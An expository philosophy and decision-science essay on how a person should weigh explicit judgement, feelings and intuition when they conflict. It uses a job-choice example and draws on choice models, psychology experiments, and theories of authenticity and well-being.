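Ruth usually chooses B over C when they are the only two jobs, but when A is also available she chooses C more than twice as often as B, even though her evaluations have not changed. Deliberation adds support only to the job it ranks highest, so B loses that support when A is available, while C never had it. A weighted sum with fixed weights could not reverse the order of B and C.

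Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if someone's choice probabilities fit this formula, only one value of α, one deliberate ranking and one set of weights (scaled to add up to 1) can produce them. Choices from sets of two and three options are enough to work these out, because they show how the odds between two options change when a third becomes available. Adding the third job raises the odds of A against both B and C, so A must be first in the deliberate ranking. Adding A lowers the odds of B against C, so B must be second.

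So an observer could in principle recover Ruth's deliberate ranking from her choices, even though she often doesn't follow it. Simply counting her choices could be very misleading. In one of Masatlioglu and Vu's examples, a person's deliberate ranking puts one option first, yet they choose it less often than any alternative in every set of two or three, because deliberation controls only a fifth of their choices and the automatic system strongly disfavours that option.

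Combining two systems that each rank options consistently can also produce inconsistent choices. Suppose deliberation ranks x above y and y above z, and decides a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the automatic system chooses among the available options in proportion to their weights, which are 1/6 for x, 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z. The person is equally likely to choose x or y, chooses y over z 55% of the time, and chooses z over x 56% of the time. This pattern would not occur if the person used only one system, or if both systems ranked the options in the same order.

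The uniqueness result assumes that α stays the same whatever options are available, but people might deliberate less when there are many options or when the options are hard to compare. To show what happens if α can vary, Masatlioglu and Vu describe someone who picks each of three options equally often when all are available, but in pairs chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 75% of the time. This behaviour fits three deliberate rankings equally well: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. With A, B and C in place of x, y and z, these are Ruth's three rankings. If the influence of deliberation shifts in unknown ways, her choices may not reveal which of the three is the deliberate one.

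Masatlioglu and Vu tested the model on an older experiment in which 88 people chose between small payments, from 7 Dutch guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. They assumed that deliberation favours earlier payments, and estimated that it controlled 62.5% of choices. The model fitted better than several standard ones, including one with twice as many adjustable parameters. But under these estimates the automatic system prefers to wait for more money, the opposite of how psychologists usually describe it. Only 18% of the participants made all their choices in line with the assumed deliberate ranking. The data are also averages across the group, so differences between people could look like a mixture of systems within each person.

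The formula does not show which psychological processes produce a choice either. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that it would also describe someone who sometimes remembers which option is best and otherwise guesses, or someone who follows a recommendation some of the time. Their automatic system covers emotional reactions as well as familiarity and quick association, so Ruth's dread of A and her hunch about C would go into a single set of weights. This would hide one of the conflicts she is trying to resolve.

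### Willpower as a cost

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Sudeep Bhatia published a different model in 2015. In their account, deliberation makes the choice, but it takes willpower to choose anything other than what feels most attractive. The further an option falls short of the emotional favourite, the more willpower it takes. In simplified form, the value of an option is:

V(x) = U(x) − h × [M(favourite) − M(x)]

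U is the deliberate value of the option, M is its emotional pull, and h is the cost of willpower. With Ruth's explicit and emotional scores, the values are:

A: 10 − h × (10 − 0) = 10 − 10h

B: 6 − h × (10 − 10) = 6

C: 0 − h × (10 − 4) = −6h

Ruth chooses A if h is below 0.4 and B if it is above. She never chooses C, because the model doesn't include her hunch.

If h is fixed, this is equivalent to a weighted sum. The emotional pull of the favourite is the same number in all three calculations, so Ruth ranks the jobs as if she had added h times their emotional scores to their explicit ones. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, the model includes an explanation for why the weight changes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia suggest that willpower is harder to exert when people are distracted or have recently used a lot of it. The evidence for distraction is mixed, and large replications have found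 almost no sign that self-control weakens with use.

The model also gives feelings a lower status than a simple sum does, because it treats a strong feeling against an option as an obstacle that deliberation has to overcome. This fits a dieter who wishes the cake were less tempting, but it fits Ruth less well if she thinks her love of home is a good reason to choose B.

### How consistent each source is alone

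If one source gave much more orderly preferences than the others, Ruth might have a reason to trust it more. Most people would probably expect explicit judgement to be the orderly one. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found the opposite in five experiments. Participants saw every possible pair from a set of eight or ten gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio, and chose one from each pair. The researchers counted how often three choices ran in a circle. In four of the experiments, they compared conditions meant to encourage more or less reliance on feeling:

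| Conditions compared | Circles, less feeling | Circles, more feeling |
|---|---|---|
| **Names or pictures (online)** | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| **Names or pictures (laboratory)** | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| **Black-and-white or colour pictures** | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| **Remembering 3 digits or 10** | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Choosing at random would produce about 14 circles with eight gadgets and about 30 with ten, so people were fairly consistent in every condition. In the remaining experiment, participants first recalled either two or ten occasions when they had been right to trust their feelings. Recalling ten is hard, and this difficulty was meant to make people trust their feelings less. When the gadgets appeared as names, participants asked to recall ten occasions made 6.3 circles on average, compared with 3.7 for those asked to recall two.

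Lee and colleagues suggest that a feeling takes in the whole object at once, while deliberation may focus on different features each time. Pictures might also help because people remember them better. To check this, the researchers showed a third laboratory group both the name and the picture of each gadget. This group had the most information but made 1.2 circles, almost as many as the group that saw only names.

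The results all point the same way, but two of the comparisons were only just statistically significant, and one had only 40 participants. Lee and colleagues also did not measure what people felt while choosing. A person who always picked the most colourful gadget would never choose in a circle, even if the colours stirred no emotion. The researchers treat emotion and intuition as one side of a single contrast, so the experiments can't show which of the two is more consistent.

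Stamos, Bruyneel and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual-Process Model of Economic Decision Making*, measured consistency by how much money people waste. In their example, a shopper has $120 to spend. Product X costs $12 and product Y costs $8, and she buys eight of X and three of Y. Later the prices swap, and she buys three of X and eight of Y, again for $120. If she had bought each basket when the other was on offer at these prices, she would have paid $100 each time for the same goods overall, so she wasted $40 in total.

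In the main study, students divided a budget between chocolate, crisps, carrots and raisins at 12 different sets of prices. They did this once when hungry and once when full, a week apart. The researchers then combined half of each person's hungry choices with half of the full ones. In a second study, with real snacks, students were remembering either eight different letters or one letter repeated eight times. The estimated share of the budget wasted was:

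| | More "intuitive" state | More "cognitive" state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hungry or full** | 2.8% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| **Hard or easy letters** | 6.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% |

Neither state clearly led to more wasteful choices, but choices from the two states together were less consistent than choices from either one. Control groups who were in the same state both times showed no significant increase in inconsistency when their choices were combined. We would expect this if people have two fairly orderly rankings and switch between them.

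However, a single valuation whose weights change would give the same result. Food is also worth more to a hungry person, so someone who buys extra chocolate before dinner has not necessarily wasted anything. The letters are a better test because they shouldn't change how much anyone needs a snack, but the increase was smaller with them. Stamos and colleagues use hunger and distraction to stand for intuition, and neither is much like Ruth's hunch about C.

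The two sets of experiments conflict on whether choices based less on deliberation are more consistent or only equally consistent. The answer may depend on the kind of choice, since the tasks were very different. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the shopping records of 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China with their choices in a task about risk. On average, the customers were about as consistent over two years of buying meat and vegetables as they were over 22 decisions about risky payments. But the people who were most consistent in the shop were no more likely than anyone else to be consistent in the experiment.

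Part of the explanation may be that shopping records are a poor measure. A statistical test could distinguish 77% of the customers from random choosers by their choices in the risk task, but only 23% by their purchases of meat and vegetables. Chen and colleagues also gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks, on risk, sharing money and food. The correlations in consistency between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency carries over to some extent between similar tasks. The study did not separate feeling, judgement and intuition, but it suggests that a source that gives orderly preferences between gadgets might not give orderly preferences between jobs.

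Consistency is also a weak reason to trust a source. Ruth could rank every job offer alphabetically by employer. She would never choose in a circle or lose money to a dealer, but she would have no reason to be pleased with the results.

### A good design can contain conflict

A well-made mind can have more than one ranking, so Ruth's three are not necessarily a sign that something is wrong. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006), Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger studied systems that make decisions for a single purpose but have limited capacity to compute. They showed mathematically that, in some cases, the best system possible within those limits contains parts that act as if they had different goals and work against each other.

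A simple animal, for example, would do best to calculate how each movement affects its chances of survival, but its brain is too small. It might manage with one circuit that pushes it towards food and another that pushes it away from shadows. When food lies in a shadow, the circuits oppose each other, and the stronger signal determines how the animal moves. Neither circuit represents what is good for the animal overall, but any single circuit as large as both combined might do worse.

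Livnat and Pippenger proved that such designs can be optimal, but not that human brains have one. Their result removes a reason for assuming that conflict must be a fault. It also shows that the parts of a system can conflict even when the whole is judged by a single standard. For an animal shaped by evolution, that standard is reproductive success. Ruth may care about other things, so conflicting sources that are optimal by that standard could still leave her with the wrong job.

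## Whether explicit judgement should have the last word

Consistency alone gives Ruth no reason to put her explicit judgement in charge. She would have a better reason if that judgement were more truly her own than her feelings or hunches, or if it responded better to whatever makes a job worth taking.

Many philosophers think that a person's real preference is the one she endorses on reflection. A task described in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) shows why this is plausible. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats on the tray she does *not* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five, although they understand the rule. If we went only by their choices, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, and the children would presumably disagree.

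### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain how one desire can be more truly a person's own than another. People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and second-order desires, which are about their own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Someone else might want his desire to concentrate on his work to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition.

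Frankfurt describes three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants to act on that desire instead. When he gives in, he can say that the craving is not really his and that he is acting against his will. The wanton addict ("wanton" is Frankfurt's word for anyone without second-order volitions) may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whatever he thought of his craving, but Frankfurt says he takes it freely because he has made the desire his own.

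Frankfurt describes three addicts who all take the drug, so an observer who went by behaviour would attribute the same preference to each. On his theory, the unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, the willing addict sides with his desire for the drug, and the wanton addict sides with neither.

This supports explicit judgement less than it may seem to. The wanton addict can deliberate as well as anyone, for instance about how to get the drug, so reasoning alone does not make a desire one's own. Frankfurt also allows that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought. A second-order volition can favour any of the three sources. Ruth may wish that her dread of A had no influence on her, or she may want to be someone who lets love of her family decide where she lives. In the second case she sides with B, although she explicitly judges A to be better.

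In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks what gives second-order volitions their authority. They are desires too, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Suppose the unwilling addict also has a second-order desire to live recklessly, and does not care which of his two second-order desires wins. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires. A third-order desire could settle the conflict, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

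Frankfurt had foreseen this objection and replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, he has decided that this wish raises no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to ask the next question does not show that the desire is one's own. And if commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. When Ruth considers her offers, she normally asks which job is most worth taking, and rarely asks which of her desires she would like to act on.

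### Valuing and merely wanting

Watson instead distinguishes what a person values from what merely motivates her. To value something is to think it good or worth doing, which usually brings some desire for it. But people can want things they do not value. In one of his examples, a woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. In another, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good in the act, so the urge has no weight in their judgement, rather than being outweighed. More often, a person sees some good in a thing but wants it more than she values it.

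Watson also contrasts two men who live without sex. The first has concluded that celibacy is more fulfilling, but he admits that he is giving up something good. The second thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he is losing anything. Only the first man's desire reflects something he values. Ruth could ask whether her dread of A also reflects something she values. If she thinks that being far from her family would be a real loss, it does, even if she takes the job.

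On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values and her factual beliefs together lead to an all-things-considered judgement about what to do. She can reject any one value, but only by relying on others, because if she rejected them all she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. Watson uses this account to stop the regress. A person's values need no higher-level endorsement, because she uses them to endorse or reject everything else.

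Some feelings sound like values but aren't. A woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it, yet see no reason to stay married. Watson also mentions someone who is uneasy about moving away from their family only because of their upbringing, and who doesn't think it would be wrong to go. Ruth's dread could be like this.

Values can include feelings. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and someone who took tasteless capsules that kept her fed and free of hunger might think she had lost something worth having.

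A desire can sway explicit judgement by making its object seem good for as long as the desire lasts. This is why Watson appeals to cool moments, but people can misjudge in those moments too. Office workers with full stomachs underestimated how much they would want chocolate later, and calm students may have misjudged what they would do when aroused. Watson also concedes that crediting most people with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction, and that some of a person's conflicts may have no resolution.

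Another difficulty is where values come from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from infancy to like the lives it has planned for them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points out that these people may well have the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and that his own theory faces the same problem. They might calmly and sincerely endorse their lives, but only because the state conditioned them to.

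### What a person would want after more reflection

Theories of idealised preference are meant to correct for mistakes like these. They treat what a person endorses today only as evidence of what she would prefer with more information, experience and reflection. If Ruth ranks A first because she has misread the rent, her idealised preference may be for B.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt suggested testing a person's desires by having her repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they might affect those desires. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive. A fear of flying would fail the test if it faded as the passenger dwelt on the safety record, but would pass if it survived, however excessive it seemed to other people.

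But different procedures may give different answers. Ruth and a careers adviser could go through salaries, rents and the survival rates of new firms. She could instead picture an ordinary Tuesday in each job or, under ideal conditions, try each one for a year. The first procedure favours whatever is easy to put into words or numbers, and asking people for their reasons can change which poster they take home.

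The order in which Ruth tried the jobs could affect which one she preferred, even though trying them all sounds fairer. If she starts with C and gets used to making her own decisions, the large employer in the distant city may then feel stifling. If she starts with A and gets used to clear rules and a reliable salary, C may feel chaotic. The same three years in a different order could therefore lead her to prefer C in one case and A in the other. David Sobel raised this kind of problem in 1994. Even if her memory could be erased after each trial, she would need all the memories back at the end to compare the jobs, and it is hard to say how anybody would react to that.

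Somebody has to decide which procedure is right. If Ruth decides by reflecting, the result may depend on how she reflects about the choice of procedure, which is much like the regress that troubled Frankfurt. She could accept only the rankings that every reasonable procedure would produce. Every procedure might put offer D last, since that firm once treated her badly. But if the procedures disagreed about A, B and C, her idealised preference would leave the order of those three unsettled, and that is what she needs to know.

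### A hidden utility function

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. That year he and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed what goals a very capable machine should take from people. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed giving such a machine an idealised version of what people want, which would be easier if their wants were consistent.

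Muehlhauser suggested that people may choose inconsistently because Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed valuation all influence their choices. The goal-directed system, which calculates values from predicted outcomes, might contain something like a coherent utility function that stays hidden because the other two systems interfere. A woman's habitual system might still value a cheese she has always enjoyed after someone has poisoned it, but she would hardly defend that as one of her values. Muehlhauser thought that people who reflected might likewise reject all Pavlovian and habitual valuations as the output of crude shortcuts that evolved because planning takes so much computation. A machine could then learn from the goal-directed system alone.

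He presented this as a possibility, and admitted that nobody knew how the three systems combine or whether the goal-directed one has a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. Somebody might keep the tidy system and find that love and friendship had been in the ones they discarded.

This worry is serious because part of being fond of a friend is being drawn to her company and feeling at ease in familiar routines, and a system that only predicted outcomes might miss both. But goal-directed values can also depend on feelings, so the system Muehlhauser wanted to keep may already include love.

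Another objection is that natural selection acted on the behaviour that all the systems produced together, so none of them is guaranteed to work well alone. For example, if hunger reliably draws animals to food, their planning system could undervalue eating without harming them. Even if Muehlhauser was right, this would not put explicit judgement in charge, since even rats have goal-directed valuation.

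Sotala takes nearly the opposite view, that values are concepts people have learned to associate with good or bad feelings because those concepts stand for situations that brought rewards in the past. A machine trying to learn what people value would therefore have to study their feelings. Sotala prioritises what people like over what they want, since wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but describes this as a preliminary conjecture.

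### Acting better than one's own judgement

Reflection may be incomplete or start from the wrong values. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that a person can also act well by going against her explicit judgement. Her example is the hero of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy who helps a man called Jim escape from slavery. Huckleberry believes, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, fails to find one, and decides to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he can't. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well give up on being good.

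Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement *akrasia*. Arpaly calls this case inverse akrasia because Huckleberry does the right thing by failing to do what he thinks is right. She doesn't think this is luck. He has travelled with Jim, talked with him and even apologised to him, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he never puts this into words. If this is why he can't betray Jim, he is acting for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one.

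Arpaly contrasts him with Ron, an extremist who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara but holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He follows his explicit judgement and acts correctly, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

Jonathan Bennett read the novel differently, seeing Huckleberry as merely soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huckleberry would deserve no praise if his reluctance were only a reflex, like the human weakness for animals with big eyes. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* argues that he shows what Bernard Williams called a moral incapacity, meaning roughly that his character makes him unable to turn Jim in. The novel may not settle which reading is right, but people like Huckleberry exist. Arpaly describes a student who waves a copy of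 *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of selfishness, and then loses sleep helping classmates.

If Arpaly is right, explicit judgement is not always the best guide to what one should do, but it does not follow that Huckleberry really prefers to protect Jim. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) come closer to that claim in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, which holds that people deserve praise or blame for an action to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and fit the rest of their personality. By that test, Huckleberry's friendship with Jim could be more fully his own than an opinion about property that he picked up from his neighbours. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* objects to using such cases to support theories of a real self, and recommends that philosophers who base praise on the quality of a person's will stop talking about real selves. Readers can admire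 what Huckleberry does without deciding which of his preferences is the real one.

Arpaly makes a similar claim about rationality, which the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) endorses. When someone's best judgement is badly irrational, she may be more rational if she doesn't follow it. Suppose Ruth had ranked A first because of absurd reasoning about her career, but had taken B because she dreaded loneliness. She would have been responding to something that mattered, even though she thought she was being weak.

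However, this is hard to turn into advice. Huckleberry can't see that his judgement is wrong, though an observer can. If Ruth decides to ignore her explicit judgement because she thinks it is irrational, she is making another explicit judgement, which could also be wrong. Acting on whatever she feels unable to resist would be no safer, because people also feel unable to resist drugs.

### Feelings that pick up what reasons leave out

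Ruth can take a feeling into account without simply obeying it. Suppose a woman takes martial arts classes for exercise and self-defence. She calculates that she would get both in less time by jogging to work and carrying Mace, a defensive spray. Yet the thought of giving up the classes makes her sad, even when she imagines being just as fit and safe without them. Her sadness suggests that she has another reason for going, perhaps just that she thinks martial arts are cool. If so, she left that reason out of her explicit comparison and should include it.

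This fits a theory Sotala describes, in which emotions result from appraisals, or quick evaluations of a situation. People feel sad when they appraise something they value as lost, so events with little in common can cause sadness. Psychologists who hold this theory give the example of a parent's death and a child's birth, either of which can make someone sad if it seems to involve such a loss.

The woman imagined that the alternative met all her stated reasons, then checked whether the feeling remained. Ruth could do the same by imagining that A came with good friends nearby and free flights home every weekend. If her dread lifts, it was about loneliness, and she can check whether her explicit comparison gave loneliness enough weight. If it doesn't lift, she may have missed something else, or she may be afraid of change. A feeling of loss doesn't prove that there is a good reason behind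 it, since people can also be sad to give up a habit that does nothing for them. Ruth would be using her feelings as evidence while still making the decision by explicit judgement.

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, gives feeling and intuition a larger role. Some psychologists and philosophers have questioned moral intuitions on the grounds that they come from fast, automatic emotional reactions. Railton replies that brain research increasingly shows that the emotional system learns flexibly, adjusting its evaluations with experience. An intuition might therefore draw on far more experience than a person could put into words. Someone who overrules it for the three or four reasons she can list may be ignoring most of what she knows.

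But a system can learn the wrong things. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that moral intuitions may be learned, but argues that philosophers still need to give reasons to trust them before relying on them. Huckleberry learned to see Jim as an equal by spending time with him, but he also learned from a slave-owning town to feel ashamed of helping him.

To tell a well-trained intuition from a badly trained one, a person has to ask what experience formed it, which normally takes explicit judgement. This doesn't require explicit judgement to override intuition whenever they conflict. Ruth might judge, for good reasons, that her hunches about people she has worked with are reliable and should outweigh her written comparison, but that her hunches about the prospects of new firms should not. She would then follow her intuition about those people because she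 had explicitly judged it reliable.

### Whether judgement can overrule the strongest desire

For explicit judgement to have the last word, it must also be able to control what a person does. In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, the philosopher Julia Haas considers a puzzle about this kind of control. Suppose Sally wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else, but judges that she shouldn't eat it. If people's intentional actions always follow their strongest desire, she cannot intentionally refuse the pie while she wants it most. Yet people regularly seem to resist their strongest desires.

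Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that a person may be disposed to have helpful thoughts at the right moment, such as the thought that cookies are unappealing lumps of fat. Alfred Mele describes a man who is watching television and wants to keep watching more than he wants to paint the shed. He can still want to order himself to get up and paint, and the order may shift his attention enough to get him moving. Chandra Sripada divides the mind into an emotional system and a deliberative one. Only the deliberative system can block the other, so Sally's judgement can stop her from acting on her desire for the pie even while that desire remains her strongest.

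Haas rejects all three, and argues that a mind with Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed systems needs some way of choosing between them. She adopts Daw, Niv and Dayan's idea that the system with the least uncertain estimate takes control, and on her account the others then no longer influence the choice. Control depends on accuracy, not on how high a value a system assigns to its best option. Sally's goal-directed system might assign a value of 9 to refusing the pie and her habitual system a value of 6 to eating it, but if the habitual system seems more accurate in this familiar situation, she will eat the pie.

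Once one system has won, no other system is left to overrule it, so Haas concludes that nobody can resist their strongest desire in the strict sense. But people can control *very strong* desires. If the goal-directed system wins, Sally will refuse the pie, however tempting it is. Haas adds that people can do this best by understanding how the competition works. For example, Sally might have lunch somewhere new, where her habits are based on little past experience.

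If this is correct, deliberation controls a choice only when it wins a competition that it does not arbitrate, and self-control is not a higher part of the mind defeating a lower one. The account depends on one system taking over completely, but a weighted mixture of habitual and goal-directed values best fit the data from Daw and colleagues' two-step experiment. Haas replies that the systems may exchange information first and still compete at the moment of decision.

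Even if the brain selects the most accurate system, this would not show that a person ought to follow it. A system can accurately predict rewards that she would rather not pursue. For example, an addict's habits may be an excellent guide to what will relieve the craving.

### What people believe about the head and the heart

Whether people think a person should follow intuition or deliberation depends on the decision. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments on this. In the first, 654 people said whether decisions in various areas of life should rest on intuition or on deliberation. Their answers differed between areas and helped to predict how they said they would choose themselves. The second experiment, with 555 people, found that people judge the authenticity of a choice differently depending on whether it was made intuitively or deliberately.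 An earlier version of the work, *You Should Really Think This Through*, gives the example of choosing a romantic partner, where careful deliberation could seem inauthentic. People's views about which method took less effort or was more reliable did not fully explain these effects.

People favour deliberation for difficult reasoning problems. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,066 people in total. Participants read descriptions of someone who either followed their intuition or thought hard about problems, and who was usually right or usually wrong, then rated that person's reasoning from 0 to 10. In every study they rated those who deliberated higher, even when the intuitive and the deliberate reasoner were both right 95% of the time. The result held in France and India as well as in English-speaking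 countries, and two versions of ChatGPT gave similar ratings.

In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on someone to solve a problem. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the equally accurate person who used intuition. (The contestants were fictitious, and everyone received the money.)

De Neys and Raoelison also made some participants answer within about six seconds while remembering a pattern. These participants still preferred deliberators, though sometimes by less. In the most demanding version, when the description did not mention accuracy, the preference was 1.9 points under pressure and 2.8 points after time to think. People's respect for deliberation therefore seems to be largely intuitive. De Neys and Raoelison do not expect this respect to extend to subjective matters, such as when someone asks "Do you love me?" and may not be pleased if their partner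 stops to think.

These studies cannot show which source should have authority over a person's choices. Someone who trusts deliberation because of a quick intuition has not shown that deliberation deserves that trust. People can also be wrong about which method is best. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, people preferred to use intuition when judging strangers' characteristics from short videos. Across 21,739 judgements by 380 people, intuition was neither more nor less accurate than deliberation.

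*The Head, Heart, and Soul* argues that people use their idea of someone's true self to decide whether that person's authentic preference lies in the gut or in deliberation. If they assume that everyone is good deep down, they will tend to see whichever source favours the decent action as expressing the true self. They would then be reporting what they approve of rather than discovering which preference is the person's own. Culture may also matter, since there is evidence that people in East Asia, unlike Westerners, see deliberate choices as the better expression of the true self.

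A person's beliefs about how to decide still have some bearing on what she endorses. If Ruth thinks, after reflection, that people should choose where to live by how a place makes them feel, then she could take B against her own comparison of the jobs and still be following her judgement about how much that comparison should count.

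## Whether the overruled evaluations still count

If Ruth takes B because of how she feels about it, she may still think A was the better job, and if she takes A, she may still dread the distant city. An overruled evaluation can persist after the choice, and even if she was right to overrule it, it may still affect how good the outcome is for her.

Tomasik mentions a monk who chooses to fast for two weeks for a higher calling. Suppose hunger makes him miserable the whole time, but he never doubts that he is right to fast. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter to well-being, would say the fast is bad for him unless it brings enough joy to make up for the hunger. Someone who thinks people are better off whenever they get what they choose would say the fast is good for him.

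### Elections in the brain

Tomasik compares a choice to an election among parts of the brain. When a tired man is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up to answer a comment, some groups of neurons drive him toward sleep and others toward replying, and the side with more support wins. If replying wins by 55% to 45%, he has only a weak preference for it. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a much larger margin. The number of neurons involved matters too, and scalding water makes a great many of them send strong signals.

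Tomasik thinks it usually makes no difference whether we count every vote or only the result. If the man replies, he satisfies 55 votes and frustrates 45, which leaves 10, the same as the margin. The margin already takes the losing votes into account. Suppose the monk's brain votes 60 to 40 for fasting, a margin of 20. Someone who subtracts another 40 for his hunger will get −20 and conclude that the fast is bad for him, but they will have counted the hunger twice.

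Overruled evaluations need separate attention when the resulting choice misrepresents them. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre sends a signal that flips from negative to positive before it reaches the part that controls action, so the mind seeks out whatever makes it suffer. Going by its behaviour, we would say it prefers to suffer. Tomasik calls this a "rigged election" and thinks we should care mostly about the original feeling, and so should want the suffering to stop.

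Human brains don't usually reverse their signals, but people can want things they don't like. Tomasik suggests that we should also care somewhat about the preferences of the parts of the brain that are overruled. He explores a view that gives extra weight to the parts that produce pleasure and suffering. Other parts may still override them if they seem to express genuine preferences rather than distort the outcome.

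The comparison doesn't give us a way to tell a genuine vote from a fraudulent one. If votes measure how much each part influences behaviour, no election can be rigged, because the winning side always had more influence. If they measure something else, such as how strongly a person feels, we need a way to compare the monk's misery with his conviction that he ought to fast.

### Four kinds of welfare

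These two states may be too different to count as votes of the same kind. At least four kinds of state might make a life go better or worse from the person's own point of view:

| Kind of welfare | What the monk has | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonic states** (pleasant or unpleasant experiences) | Misery from hunger | Emotional |
| **Felt desires** (attractions and aversions that pull on attention) | Thoughts that keep returning to bread | Emotional |
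| **Belief-like preferences** (judgements about what is better) | A conviction that the fast is worthwhile | Explicit |
| **Choice-based preferences** (what a person chooses or would choose) | Refusing food every day | Whichever source wins |

The table has no row for intuition because it sorts evaluations by the kind of state they are, and an evaluation is intuitive because of how it arises. Ruth's sense that C is the right move is a judgement about what is better, so it is a belief-like preference even though she can't give reasons for it. If it also keeps drawing her attention back to C, it is partly a felt desire. Anyone who holds that judgements matter to well-being therefore has to decide whether a hunch matters as much as a reasoned judgement.

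Choices probably matter least in themselves. Someone almost completely paralysed by a stroke can choose very little, but pain, friendship and news from home may matter to them as much as ever. When it seems important that people get what they choose, that may be because of the feelings, desires and judgements behind the choice.

Probably no one can find a principled way to trade these kinds of welfare off against each other, even within one person. We might measure a felt desire by how hard it is to stop attending to its object, and an unpleasant feeling by its immediate effects on the mind. But we couldn't use either measure to work out how much conviction would make up for an hour of hunger. The monk could set the rate himself by judging how much his hunger matters, but that judgement is one of the evaluations the rate is meant to compare. If we measured all welfare by such judgements,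 we would also have to ignore the pain of any animal that makes none.

One could also treat a person as several moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake), one for each kind of welfare. The monk who is hungry and the monk who judges would then be a little like two people sharing a body. The monk's choice to go hungry would no longer be enough to justify the hunger, because one person's choice doesn't normally excuse another's suffering. But we still wouldn't know how to weigh one kind of welfare against another, since comparing welfare between people is at least as hard as comparing it within one person.

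Anyone who takes the idea literally also has to decide how many moral patients there are. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers this problem for minds that contain smaller minds. Counting only the smallest minds would leave out the monk as a whole, and counting only the largest would leave out his parts. Counting every combination would produce too many, since even ten parts can form 1,023 different groups, many of them nearly identical. Tomasik finds no method that works well, and for now settles for counting the most obvious individuals at each obvious level.

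That method could count the monk's hunger twice, once for a part of his brain and once for him as a whole. If both have the same experience, it seems better to count it once, since there is only one episode of hunger. Dividing him into several patients may help us notice a kind of welfare we had overlooked, but it should not increase the amount of suffering we count.

### Desires for things that appeal

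According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, accepts the theory but argues that "want" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, so he wants to do anything he does voluntarily. In the other sense, he wants only what he finds attractive. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to go for a walk but spends the afternoon visiting a depressed acquaintance who relies on him. In the behavioural sense, he most wants to make the visit, though nothing about it appeals to him.

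Heathwood argues that only desires involving genuine attraction affect well-being. If so, an overruled desire can count in full while the desire that overruled it counts for nothing. Suppose a smoker quits and craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month. In the behavioural sense, he most wants not to smoke, and that desire is satisfied at every moment, so a theory based on behavioural desires implies that he had a good month. The smoker would say it was awful. Quitting is normally worth it for later health, but if an unrelated brain aneurysm killed him at the end of the month, Heathwood thinks he would have been better off smoking.

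A perfectly cool and rational being that wants things only in the behavioural sense would get nothing out of winning a game of chess, because it has no interest in winning and no objection to losing. Heathwood says that people who think such a being would be better off winning may be picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things.

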